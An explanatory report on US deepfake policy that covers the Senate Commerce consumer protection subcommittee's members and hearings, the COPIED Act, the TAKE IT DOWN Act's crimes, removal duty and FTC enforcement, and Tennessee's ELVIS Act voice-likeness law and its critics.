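# The Senate Commerce consumer protection subcommittee and deepfake legislation

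## The subcommittee, its members and its part in deepfake policy

The Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Technology, and Data Privacy is one of six subcommittees of the US Senate's Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (the Commerce Committee). It oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, chairs the subcommittee. Several of its members have written or sponsored bills on deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not.

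Most of the argument is about three measures. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law since May 2025, targets sexual images published without the subject's consent. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects voices from AI imitation. The NO FAKES Act would create a comparable right nationwide. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the full Commerce Committee, blocked it on the Senate floor in September and November 2026. As is normal, the subcommittee itself did not vote on any of the three.

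### Who does what

A Senate subcommittee is a small group of a committee's members who handle part of its subject. They call witnesses, question companies and officials, and put evidence on the public record. On Commerce, the full committee handles the bills and holds the markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the whole Senate. After that, supporters can seek a recorded vote, which uses scarce floor time, or ask for unanimous consent, which passes the bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects.

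The Senate generally refers bills to committees by subject. The TAKE IT DOWN Act amends the Communications Act and gives the FTC a new enforcement duty, so it went to the Commerce Committee, and the full committee approved it in July 2024. The NO FAKES Act would create something close to a property right in a person's voice and likeness, so it went to the Judiciary Committee.

Senator Marsha Blackburn chairs both the Commerce subcommittee and Judiciary's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, according to her office. Because the two panels have similar names and the same chair, it is easy to credit the wrong one. Chris Coons of Delaware, the lead Democrat on the NO FAKES Act, sits on her Judiciary subcommittee but not on the Commerce Committee. The U.S. Senate's *Committee Assignments of the 119th Congress* lists Cruz on both full committees.

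### The members, and who leads them in 2027

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Cantwell Announce Commerce Subcommittee Rosters for 119th Congress* lists eight Republicans and seven Democrats on the subcommittee for the Congress that runs from January 2025 to January 2027. The Republicans are Blackburn, John Thune of South Dakota, Deb Fischer of Nebraska, Jerry Moran of Kansas, Todd Young of Indiana, John Curtis of Utah, Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming. John Hickenlooper of Colorado is the ranking member, or leader of the minority party's members. The other Democrats are Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, Brian Schatz of Hawaii, Ed Markey of Massachusetts, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware. Cruz and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the ranking member of the full committee, belong to every subcommittee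 ex officio.

Seven of these senators matter most for deepfake policy. Two of the bills in the table are about labels. Schatz's AI Labeling Act would require developers to label AI-generated content, and the COPIED Act would protect information about where content came from.

| Senator | Place on the subcommittee | Deepfake bills |
|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn (R) | Chair | NO FAKES Act (lead Republican); COPIED Act (co-lead) |
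| John Hickenlooper (D) | Ranking member | TAKE IT DOWN Act (cosponsor) |
| Amy Klobuchar (D) | Member | TAKE IT DOWN Act (lead Democrat); NO FAKES Act (cosponsor) |
| Cynthia Lummis (R) | Member | TAKE IT DOWN Act (cosponsor) |
| Brian Schatz (D) | Member | AI Labeling Act (lead sponsor) |
| Ted Cruz (R) | Ex officio | TAKE IT DOWN Act (lead sponsor) |
| Maria Cantwell (D) | Ex officio | COPIED Act (lead sponsor) |

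Blackburn will soon leave the chair. On November 3, 2026, Tennessee elected her governor with 45.5 percent of the vote to 43 percent for the Democrat Jerri Green. She intends to keep her Senate seat until she takes the oath, which would let her choose her own interim successor (Bacallao, 2026, *Tennessee elects Blackburn as first female governor by thin margin*). The inauguration is on January 16, 2027, and her resignation is expected moments before it (Motycka, *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn’s Senate Replacement*). Her appointee can hold the seat only until the election of November 7, 2028 (Skinner, 2026, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*).

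Blackburn would have lost the chair anyway, because Democrats won the Senate on the same day. Republicans had held it 53 to 47, and Stanton and Bickerton (2026), in *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*, counted seven Democratic gains with two races still too close to call. The majority party chairs the committees and subcommittees, so a Democrat will take over once the new Senate adopts its committee assignments, which could happen shortly before or after Blackburn resigns. Seniority usually matters most in choosing committee chairs, as Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* explains, which favors Cantwell for the full committee, a post she has held before. Hickenlooper chaired the subcommittee when Democrats last had the majority. Klobuchar, who is next after him on the roster, is also leaving because she was elected governor of Minnesota. The subcommittee will therefore lose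 Blackburn, the lead Republican on the NO FAKES Act, and Klobuchar, the lead Democrat on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, at almost the same time.

### The hearings

The subcommittee held two hearings relevant to deepfakes, both in the previous Congress, when it was called the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security. Hickenlooper was the chair and Blackburn was the ranking member.

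The earlier hearing took place on September 12, 2023. The Senate Commerce Committee published the transcript as *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The witnesses were Victoria Espinel of BSA, a software trade group; Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University; Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights; and Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group. They urged Congress to legally require AI companies to be transparent, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Should Mandate AI Guidelines for Transparency and Labeling, Say Witnesses* (2023) reported.

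Deepfakes were a side topic that day, and the senators raised them mainly as a problem of fraud and false news. Cantwell described a family in Pierce County, Washington, who got a call in what sounded like their daughter's voice. The caller said that she had been in a car accident and that a man would hurt her unless they wired $10,000. Cantwell also recalled a fake image of a bombing at the Pentagon that had briefly moved the stock market, and said she planned to introduce legislation. Hickenlooper and Thune wrote to the White House science office the same day, asking for federal standards that would help consumers recognise AI-generated content. Blackburn spent more of her time on privacy law, where she wanted a federal standard first so that people could protect what she calls the "virtual you."

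By the hearing on November 19, 2024, the emphasis had changed. The Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025), shows that much of the most specific testimony was about nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning nude or sexual images of an identifiable person, real or AI-made, published without that person's consent. Two of the four witnesses still spoke mostly about fraud, the subject in the hearing's title. They were Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports and Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that certifies where images come from.

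Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who specialises in detecting fakes, explained why the problem had spread beyond celebrities. Putting a person into a fake sexual image had once taken thousands of photographs of them but now took only one. Cloning a voice required about 20 seconds of audio. He cited a survey of 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2 percent said they had been victims of AI-made NCII and 1.8 percent admitted to making it. Farid thought both numbers must be too low, which seems right, since many victims never find out and many culprits would not confess. Klobuchar's claim that about 96 percent of deepfake videos online are nonconsensual pornography needs more caution, because the figure matches a 2019 count by the company Deeptrace, made well before today's image generators existed.

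Dorota Mani, the fourth witness, had the most direct experience. Boys at Westfield High School had used AI to make sexually explicit images of her 14-year-old daughter and other girls. The school imposed a suspension of about a day and said it could do no more without state or federal laws. Mani did not fully accept this, since every school has a code of conduct. She thanked the Commerce Committee for approving the TAKE IT DOWN Act unanimously that July and asked the full Senate to pass it. She valued the bill's removal requirement above its criminal penalties because lawsuits are expensive, many victims do not want to press charges, and some just want the picture taken down.

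She also said that another family, in Texas, had spent eight months asking Snapchat to remove images of their daughter, and that the images came down about 24 hours after Cruz personally contacted the company. The account is second-hand, but it suggests that the company could act fast and had no strong reason to, which is nearly the whole case for a legal deadline. Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, said he had made such calls himself and that nobody should need a senator for this. Klobuchar told the hearing that the bill would give platforms 48 hours.

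The witnesses wanted Congress to go further and target those who provide or support the tools. Farid did not think 12-year-olds should go to jail for using a tool that someone had given them. He would rather go after the people who build and advertise "undressing" apps, the card companies that process the payments and the search engines that lead children to the apps. Brookman suggested that offering a tool for making intimate images of real people should perhaps be illegal. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover toolmakers or payment firms.

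Brookman's complaints about the FTC matter more now that Congress has made it the enforcer of the removal duty. The agency had fewer staff than in 1980. It usually could not fine a company for breaking the law, and after the Supreme Court's AMG ruling, it often could not make fraudsters return the money they had taken. It had recently adopted a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, and was considering extending it to the impersonation of individuals, including by deepfake.

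None of the witnesses came from a free-speech or digital-rights group. There was little discussion at the hearing of the First Amendment objections that dominate the later debate.

After Blackburn became chair, she took up deepfakes in her Judiciary subcommittee instead. She led a hearing there in May 2025 called "The Good, The Bad, The Ugly," at which she urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, and another in July 2025 on personal data. Her office's account does not make clear that both were Judiciary subcommittee hearings. The Commerce panel's web page, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Technology, and Data Privacy*, lists only one hearing under the panel's present name, on integrity in sports. If that list is complete, the Commerce subcommittee has held no deepfake hearing since November 2024.

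### The COPIED Act

In July 2024, Cantwell introduced the legislation she had promised, the Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act, or COPIED Act, with Blackburn and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. It deals with provenance, the record of where a file came from and whether AI made it. The bill would have a federal standards agency develop technical standards for these records and for detecting synthetic content. Makers of AI tools would have to let users attach provenance information to their work, and nobody could remove or alter it to deceive people. The bill would also bar companies from training AI on labelled work without the owner's permission, which is a large part of its appeal to musicians and news publishers.

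Farid's testimony helps explain why the bill needs a ban on tampering. He described three ways to mark a file. Metadata is text attached to the file, and anyone who knows it is there can delete it. A watermark is embedded in the image or sound itself and is harder to remove, but a skilled person often can. The third method is to extract a digital signature from the content and store it on the company's server, so that the company can later recognise the file and reattach the lost label. Farid thought each method was weak alone but the three together would deal with a good part of the problem.

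Labels would miss a substantial part of the problem. Ibrahim pointed out that bad actors can use open-source models that no one controls, and they will not label anything. Labels also do little for a girl in the position of Mani's daughter, because a fake nude can humiliate her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. The COPIED Act looks more useful against scams and false news, where the harm depends on fooling people.

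The bill has made little progress. Hickenlooper told the November 2024 hearing that the committee had not yet considered it. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025. There is no sign that the committee has marked it up since, and it will lapse again in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

### The law that the later measures build on

Mani also asked Congress to reform Section 230, which comes up in nearly every dispute over deepfakes and platforms. This 1996 provision gives websites and apps general immunity for what their users post. If a student uploads a fake nude of a classmate, the classmate can sue the student but usually not the site. Mani wanted Congress to leave clause (c)(2) unchanged, which protects sites that remove objectionable material in good faith. The immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, so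 whether it applies to a new law depends largely on whether that law falls into either category.

For copyright Congress built a different system, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It is the best-known example of notice and takedown, a system in which a platform must remove material after receiving a valid complaint about it. Strictly speaking, removal is the price of a safe harbor, which is protection from liability for a platform that follows set procedures. The process has four steps:

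1. The copyright owner sends the platform a notice identifying the material.
2. The platform removes it promptly and tells the person who posted it.
3. That person may send a counter-notice, a formal reply asking for the material to be restored.
4. The platform puts it back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has gone to court.

Platforms risk an expensive lawsuit if they ignore a notice, but very little if they remove a lawful post. They therefore tend to remove posts before checking the complaint, so a false complaint can take down a legal video. The counter-notice is the main remedy, but it is hard to say whether a deepfake law needs one, since a victim of NCII has good reason not to want the images back online while a court decides.

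In the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a digital forgery is a realistic fake intimate image of an identifiable person, and a covered platform is a website or app subject to the removal duty. The NO FAKES Act concerns digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made versions of a real person's voice or visual likeness and need not be sexual. That bill and the ELVIS Act build on the right of publicity, the right to control the use of one's name, likeness or voice, which so far exists mostly under state law. Because many states already have such a right, a federal version raises the question of whether it would preempt, or displace, state law.

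## The TAKE IT DOWN Act: passage, removal duty and enforcement

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) and requires platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. The criminal ban took effect when President Trump signed the bill on May 19, 2025, while platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains. Most of the free-speech dispute is about the removal duty, which covers more images than the criminal ban and has fewer safeguards.

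### From bill to law

Cruz unveiled the bill at a Washington news conference on June 18, 2024 (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*). Nearly every state already had a law against nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), and 29 had laws that explicitly covered deepfakes. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s TAKE IT DOWN Act Clears Commerce Committee* argued that these state laws were not enough because their definitions and penalties varied and prosecution was uneven. In 2022, Congress had also given victims a right to sue, but victims often do not know who posted the image.

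Cruz held a field hearing with victims in Dallas that June, and he later credited four people with driving the bill forward. Elliston Berry was 14 when a boy at her school used AI to make deepfakes of her, and her Texas family spent months asking Snapchat to act. Francesca Mani's mother, Dorota, testified to the subcommittee. The other two cases did not begin with AI. Breeze Liu had found a real video of herself on a pornography site, and Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina legislator, lost his son to suicide after a blackmailer threatened to spread the boy's intimate photos. These two cases help explain why the Act also covers real images and threats.

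The full Senate passed the bill unanimously in December 2024, five months after the Commerce Committee approved it. The House did not vote before the Congress ended, so the sponsors had to reintroduce it. The Senate passed it unanimously again on February 13, 2025. In March, Melania Trump joined a roundtable with victims to press the House to pass the bill, which it did on April 28 by a vote of 409 to 2. By then more than 120 organizations, including Meta, Google, TikTok and X, supported the bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*.

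The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Klobuchar Bill to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’* lists the 2025 cosponsors, who include subcommittee Republicans Blackburn, Capito, Curtis, Lummis and Young. Hickenlooper was the only Democrat on the subcommittee to join Klobuchar. Thune cosponsored the 2024 version but is not on the 2025 list.

The definition of a fake seems to have narrowed before the bill became law. In the committee's July 2024 summary, a fake had to appear to "realistically depict" a person. By December, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Unanimously Passes Cruz-Klobuchar Bill Stopping AI ‘Revenge Porn’*, it had to be "indistinguishable from an authentic image," and the final law has nearly the same words. The stricter test keeps cartoons and obvious satire out of the criminal law. It may also let off someone who publishes a humiliating fake with visible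 flaws, such as a blurred neck or an extra finger. That gap should matter less as image generators improve.

### What the crime consists of

The final text, U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), has separate offenses for real images and digital forgeries, and for adults and minors. To convict someone over a digital forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

1. the defendant knowingly published it through an online service;
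2. it is an intimate image of an identifiable person, and a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one;
3. the person did not consent to its publication;
4. the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
5. what it shows is not a matter of public concern; and
6. the defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

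The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from the 2022 law that lets people sue over the disclosure of such images without their consent. The definition covers nudity and sexual acts, so a fake picture of a classmate in a bikini would normally fall outside it.

For a real image of an adult, the third element is instead that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone took or obtained the image. Agreeing to be filmed or sending a picture to a partner does not count as agreeing to publication.

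If the victim is a minor, prosecutors do not have to prove lack of consent, lack of public concern or actual harm. They instead have to prove that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. The Act leaves child pornography and obscene images of child abuse to older criminal laws, so its offenses for minors mainly cover nude images that those laws do not reach.

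Threatening to publish is a crime too, if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The maximum prison terms are:

| Victim | Publishing a real image or a forgery | Threatening to publish a real image | Threatening to publish a forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 years | 2 years | 18 months |
| Minor | 3 years | 3 years | 30 months |

Courts can add fines, and when they sentence someone for publishing, they must also order restitution to the victim and forfeiture of any proceeds and of equipment used in the crime.

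The act makes exceptions for police work, court filings, medicine, and people who disclose an image in good faith to report it or get help. A more troubling exception covers anyone who publishes an intimate image "of himself or herself." The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, warned that an abuser who appears in a sex video with the victim could use this as a defense. A court might read the exception more narrowly, but the text does not require the person to appear alone.

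### One removal request, step by step

A video-sharing app is a covered platform under the Act if it serves the public and mainly provides a forum for what users post. A site also qualifies if it publishes NCII as a regular part of its business. The Act excludes internet providers, email and services whose operators choose most of the content, such as a newspaper site with a comment section. It includes nonprofits, over which the FTC normally has little power.

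Platforms must explain their removal process in plain language, somewhere easy to find. In its guidance, the FTC encourages them to let people start a request directly from the photo or video, and to make requests easy for people without an account.

Her request must be in writing and contain four things:

1. her physical or electronic signature;
2. enough information for the app to find the video, such as a link;
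3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the app determine this; and
4. her contact details.

The person depicted can authorize a parent, lawyer or anyone else to file a removal request for her. The Act does not require her to prove her identity or make a statement under penalty of perjury.

Once the app receives a valid request, it must remove the video as soon as possible and within 48 hours, with no extra time for weekends. By the same deadline, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove any "known identical copies." *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, observes that nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable. Under the FTC's guidance, however, the woman does not have to report each duplicate herself.

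Platforms can find duplicates by hashing, which means computing a short digital fingerprint of a file and searching for the same fingerprint elsewhere. A simple hash changes completely if someone crops or compresses the video. Other methods tolerate small edits, but since the duty covers only identical copies, the victim may have to report an altered version separately. The Act also does not require platforms to block the same video if someone uploads it again later, though the FTC recommends it. The FTC also suggests sharing hashes with StopNCII.org, or with a national service for images of minors, so that other platforms can recognize the file.

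The Act does not require the app to tell the person who posted the video about the complaint, and unlike copyright law, it does not let him file a counter-notice. He has to rely on whatever appeal the app chooses to offer. A lawsuit against the app would probably fail, because the Act protects a platform that removes material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful.

That immunity applies only if the unlawful publication is "apparent" from the facts or circumstances. ZwillGen, another law firm, thinks this gives platforms the most certainty in the easiest cases and less help with hard ones, such as images with artistic or satirical significance. This limit may not matter much in practice, since Section 230 and the platforms' own terms of service already protect most decisions to remove a post.

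If the app does nothing, the woman can report it at TakeItDown.ftc.gov. According to the FTC, she uses the form to name the platform, say where the image is and describe what happened when she tried to get it removed. One report can cover up to five images. The Act gives her no right to sue the app, so she then depends on the FTC.

### Enforcement since May 2026

The Act lets the FTC fine platforms, a power it usually lacks, as Brookman had complained. It treats a platform's failure to "reasonably comply" as a breach of an FTC rule, which carries civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act does not give the agency more staff.

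The FTC began by sending letters to 15 large companies in the week before the deadline, reminding them of their duties. The recipients included Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Discord, Meta, Microsoft, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok and X. The FTC opened its complaint site on May 19, 2026, the day the removal duty began. The next day it announced warnings to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude.

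These are the toolmakers that Farid had wanted Congress to target, but the Act gives the FTC only an indirect way to reach them. The agency complained that the sites seemed to have no process for requesting removal. Its template letter, FTC (2026), states that it is not a formal finding of a violation and requests that the company contact the agency within 48 hours about its plan to comply. A site that only returns a picture to the user who ordered it could argue that it is not a forum and publishes nothing. Even if the FTC won that argument, the site might be able to comply by adding a request form and keep making fake nudes.

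The FTC does not appear to have since brought a case against a platform under the Act. On September 23, it was still asking the public for reports in its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It also does not seem to have published complaint totals, so the lack of cases could mean that platforms are mostly complying or that the agency is slow.

Criminal enforcement has gone further. James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty on April 7, 2026, and prosecutors believe he is the first person convicted under the Act. *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, describes a campaign against at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. He made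 a pornographic video that showed one woman with her father and sent it to her co-workers. He demanded nude photos from the women's mothers and threatened to circulate explicit images of their daughters if they refused. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos.

A court sentenced him to 15 years on September 8. Little of that can come from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which sets a two-year maximum for publishing a forgery of an adult and could not apply to anything he published before May 19, 2025. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse.

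The case still gives some support to the argument for a federal crime. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes. Local police charged Strahler with misdemeanors in January 2025, and after his release he kept harassing his victims until the FBI took over. But his conduct was so extreme that prosecutors had other serious charges available, so a defendant who only posted one fake would be a better test of the Act.

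### The objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warned in February 2025 that the bill would lead to censorship. Its most convincing point is that the removal duty is broader than the crime. A valid removal request need only concern an intimate image of the requester that was published without their consent. It does not have to meet the crime's public-concern and harm elements.

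If a senator sent a staff member an unwanted nude photo and a newspaper posted it on social media as evidence of harassment, a prosecution of the newspaper would probably fail because the photo is a matter of public concern. The senator could still demand its removal, and the platform would have no clear ground in the Act for refusing.

EFF also expected false complaints. The Act has no penalty for them, and platforms have the same incentive as under copyright law to remove content before checking whether the complaint is valid. With only 48 hours to decide, many platforms may rely on automated filters that make mistakes.

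The sponsors reply that the law is narrowly tailored. In their summaries, they note that it punishes only knowing publication and that a fake has to pass the "reasonable person" test. This is a good defense of the criminal provision, but it has little bearing on the removal duty. A better reply would be that intimate images are a small and recognizable category. A moderator can usually see at once whether a video contains nudity, which is much easier than working out who owns a song. Consent is harder to determine, so wrongful removals will probably affect mostly lawful adult material, including the work of people who earn a living from it.

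For the same reason, the fear of political censorship seems somewhat overstated. Trump encouraged that fear in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because nobody was treated worse online. But an insulting post, or even a deepfake of a president giving a speech, is not an intimate image, so a platform can reject a request to remove it. The danger is that a hurried platform removes it without checking. Sexual satire of politicians is at greater risk, because the platform has to decide quickly whether a crude joke is an intimate depiction.

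The Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group in Washington, organized a letter asking the Senate to fix the removal provision, and EFF joined it. They feared, among other things, that companies would weaken end-to-end encryption or scan messages on users' phones. The Act excludes email but not private messaging, and the FTC's guidance lists messaging among the services the Act may cover. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company cannot look for copies.

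The sponsors' summaries do not mention encryption. The Act's text is somewhat reassuring, since a company has to make only "reasonable" efforts to remove "known" copies, and a private chat may not count as a "forum". Explicitly excluding encrypted messages would have been safer, and victims would have lost little protection, because a company cannot find and remove images in messages it cannot read.

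The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative is the most awkward critic for the sponsors because it works for victims. In November 2024 it joined Microsoft and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in urging Congress to pass the bill. When the House passed it in April 2025, the group welcomed the new criminal offense but said the removal provision was open to misuse and might even hurt victims. Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners that March, and the group worried about selective enforcement, in which a platform on good terms with the administration might feel free to ignore removal requests while its rivals faced investigation.

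Cruz answered that the law would hold "Big Tech" accountable, but that assumes the FTC treats companies alike. So far there is no clear evidence of favoritism. The FTC sent its reminder letters to X, which Trump's ally Elon Musk owns, as well as to X's competitors. But letters are easy to send, and the worry about favoritism will remain until the agency has to choose which company to take to court.

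If a court struck down the removal duty, the criminal provision would remain in force, because the Act provides that its parts stand separately. In August 2026, Cole reports, a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-made child sexual abuse material at home if it does not depict a real child. That reasoning does not obviously threaten the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns publication and identifiable people. In July 2026, Musk's company xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology. The technology writer Masnick, in *nudify*, approved of the suit because he thought the state had banned far too much.

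## Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the 2025 fight over state AI laws

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, gives everyone a property right in their own voice, including imitations of it. It covers much more than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because the imitation does not have to be sexual or cause harm, and it can reach companies that make cloning tools. The act became an issue in the US Senate in 2025, when Cruz tried to pause state AI laws and Blackburn objected.

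### Why Tennessee acted first

Music supports more than 61,617 jobs in Tennessee and adds $5.8 billion to the state's economy, according to *PHOTOS* (2024) from the Tennessee Governor's Office. The industry had already encountered voice cloning in "Heart on My Sleeve," a song made with AI copies of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. It drew hundreds of thousands of listens before streaming services removed it, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026) from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

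Tennessee legislators passed a right of publicity law in 1984, largely so that Elvis Presley's heirs could control the use of his identity. It covered a person's name, photograph and likeness but not voice, and it applied mainly to advertising. In *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk*, the law professor Rothman (2024) found the omission of voice surprising in a state with such a large recording industry. She also thought that Tennessee's judge-made law probably protected voices already. Tennessee was the first state to write a voice protection law with AI cloning in mind, but New York and California already protected voices explicitly.

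Governor Bill Lee backed the ELVIS Act in January 2024, and both chambers passed it unanimously. He signed it in a Nashville honky-tonk on March 21, and it took effect on July 1.

### What the Act added

The final text, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), never mentions AI. It defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual," whether the sound is the person's actual voice or a simulation. A human impressionist can therefore fall within the definition as easily as a computer. The Act allows lawsuits against anyone who:

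1. knowingly uses a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness without consent to advertise, sell or raise money;
2. publishes, performs, distributes or otherwise makes available a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorize it; or
3. distributes software or another tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that its release is unauthorized.

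Before 2024, Tennessee law had only the advertising rule, which did not mention voice. The ELVIS Act added the publishing and tool provisions, neither of which requires the defendant to be selling anything.

A record label can also sue if it has an exclusive recording contract with a singer or an exclusive license to distribute the singer's recordings. It does not have to own the singer's publicity rights.

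Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity (2024), an online guide, has a marked-up copy of the whole statute, including its remedies. Courts can issue injunctions, order the destruction of offending material, and award the victim's actual losses plus the defendant's profits. Damages triple if the victim is an active member of the armed forces. Unauthorized use is also a Class A misdemeanor, punishable in Tennessee by up to 11 months and 29 days in jail. Al-Sibai, in *Experts Slam Tennessee's New Law Banning AI Impersonations*, reported fines of $50,000 per instance for distributing a cloning service, but the statute contains no such figure.

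The rights last for ten years after death and then continue until the heirs go two years without using them commercially. Keeping the person's recordings on sale counts as use, so the rights of a popular singer could last indefinitely.

There are exceptions for:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage;
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody;
- portraying someone as themselves in a film or other audiovisual work, unless it is meant to pass as an authentic recording of them and does so;
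- fleeting or incidental uses; and
- advertisements for any of these.

Every exception applies only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use. The 1984 law had exempted news coverage without that condition.

### An unlicensed song in a living singer's voice

Suppose a man uses an AI tool to make a new song in the voice of a Nashville singer, then posts it on a video platform without asking her.

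She has the strongest case against him because he made her voice available to the public knowing she had not agreed. Giving the song away or labeling it as AI would not help him, because the publishing provision does not require profit or deception. If the song mocks her, he could claim the exception for satire. Her label could sue him too, apparently even if she preferred not to.

He might also argue that federal copyright law preempts her claim. According to the *Tennessee* entry in Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, several courts have accepted this argument when the publicity claim was based on the use of a copyrighted work. The argument would probably help him more if he had sampled her records than if he had only cloned her voice for a new song.

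Her case against the toolmaker depends on what the tool is for. A voice model built to sound like her and offered under her name fits the tool provision well. A general music generator that can imitate thousands of singers fits much less easily, because the provision refers to a "particular" individual. The law firm Proskauer expects litigants to disagree about "primary purpose." Some might look at what the developer advertises, while others might say a purpose is primary only if helping people break the law is the tool's exclusive and intended use.

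The platform is at risk if it knows the song is unauthorized, and a complaint from the singer would probably give it that knowledge. But the Act has no notice-and-takedown process, so it sets no deadline for removal and offers no safe harbor to a platform that acts quickly. Phelps Dunbar, another law firm, thinks the publishing provision was probably aimed at social media companies, though it could also apply to a radio station that broadcasts an ad with a cloned voice.

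Section 230 might still protect the platform, depending on where she sues. Federal courts have assumed that Tennessee's right of publicity is intellectual property, which falls outside the immunity. But the federal appeals court that covers California limits that exception to federal intellectual property law, so a complaint that could succeed in Nashville could fail in Los Angeles.

### The criticisms

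Joseph Fishman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, warned that the bill would threaten Johnny Cash tribute bands, which deceive nobody. The wording seems to support him, because a tribute singer performs a simulation of an identifiable voice, usually without permission. The First Amendment might well protect the show, and nobody appears to have sued a tribute band under the Act. But musicians still have to rely on estates and labels choosing not to sue.

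The trade group NetChoice warned in *The Tennessee Legislature Could Make Posting Your Concert Pictures Illegal* that fans could be sued over their concert photos. But the publishing provision covers a "voice or likeness" and leaves out photographs, and the statute defines likeness as the use of an image for commercial purposes. A fan's concert video would be a stronger example because it contains the singer's actual voice.

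Technology companies objected most to liability for tools. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications firms, argued that a developer cannot predict what every user will do, so liability should fall on the person who makes and spreads the fake. It asked for an exemption for general-purpose tools and a safe harbor like the one in copyright law. The legislature adopted neither. The "primary purpose" test partly addresses this objection, but a developer cannot be sure how a court will apply it.

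CCIA also asked for a list of free-speech exceptions, and the enacted list is very similar. But CCIA wanted First Amendment protection to be one exception among several, while the Act makes it a condition of all of them. Rothman thought this would leave the scope of the exceptions unclear for a long time. A filmmaker who wants to know whether a docudrama is exempt must first work out whether the Constitution protects it, and if it does, the exception adds little.

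The RIAA, the record labels' association, defended this choice at a House subcommittee hearing in February 2024. RIAA representative Jessie Richard said that opponents who wanted categorical exemptions were seeking to allow uses that the First Amendment does not protect, according to NSAI's *LANDMARK ELVIS ACT BUILDS MOMENTUM IN TENNESSSEE HOUSE AS SINGER/ACTOR CHRISSY METZ* (2024). That is a fair point about who should win in court, but it is less help to a small creator who cannot afford to go to court and may drop a lawful project instead.

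*Why Tennessee's ELVIS Act Is the King of Artificial Intelligence Protections* (Fowler and Fowler, 2025) defends the law by arguing that before the ELVIS Act, anyone could release new works imitating a famous singer's voice without legal consequences. This claim is somewhat too strong, since Bette Midler and Tom Waits had brought well-known cases over sound-alikes in advertisements. It is more convincing for songs, and Rothman agreed that the 1984 statute would not have covered AI-generated performances.

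Another worry is that singers could lose control of their own voices. The statute makes the rights "freely assignable," and a parent can consent for a child. In an earlier Tennessee case, an appeals court held that a parent's consent to a photograph was still valid when a company used the photograph in advertising decades later. Rothman saw some protection in the new provisions, which seem to require permission from the living person rather than from whoever bought the rights. If so, a label that cloned its own artist's voice without the artist's permission could be liable to that artist.

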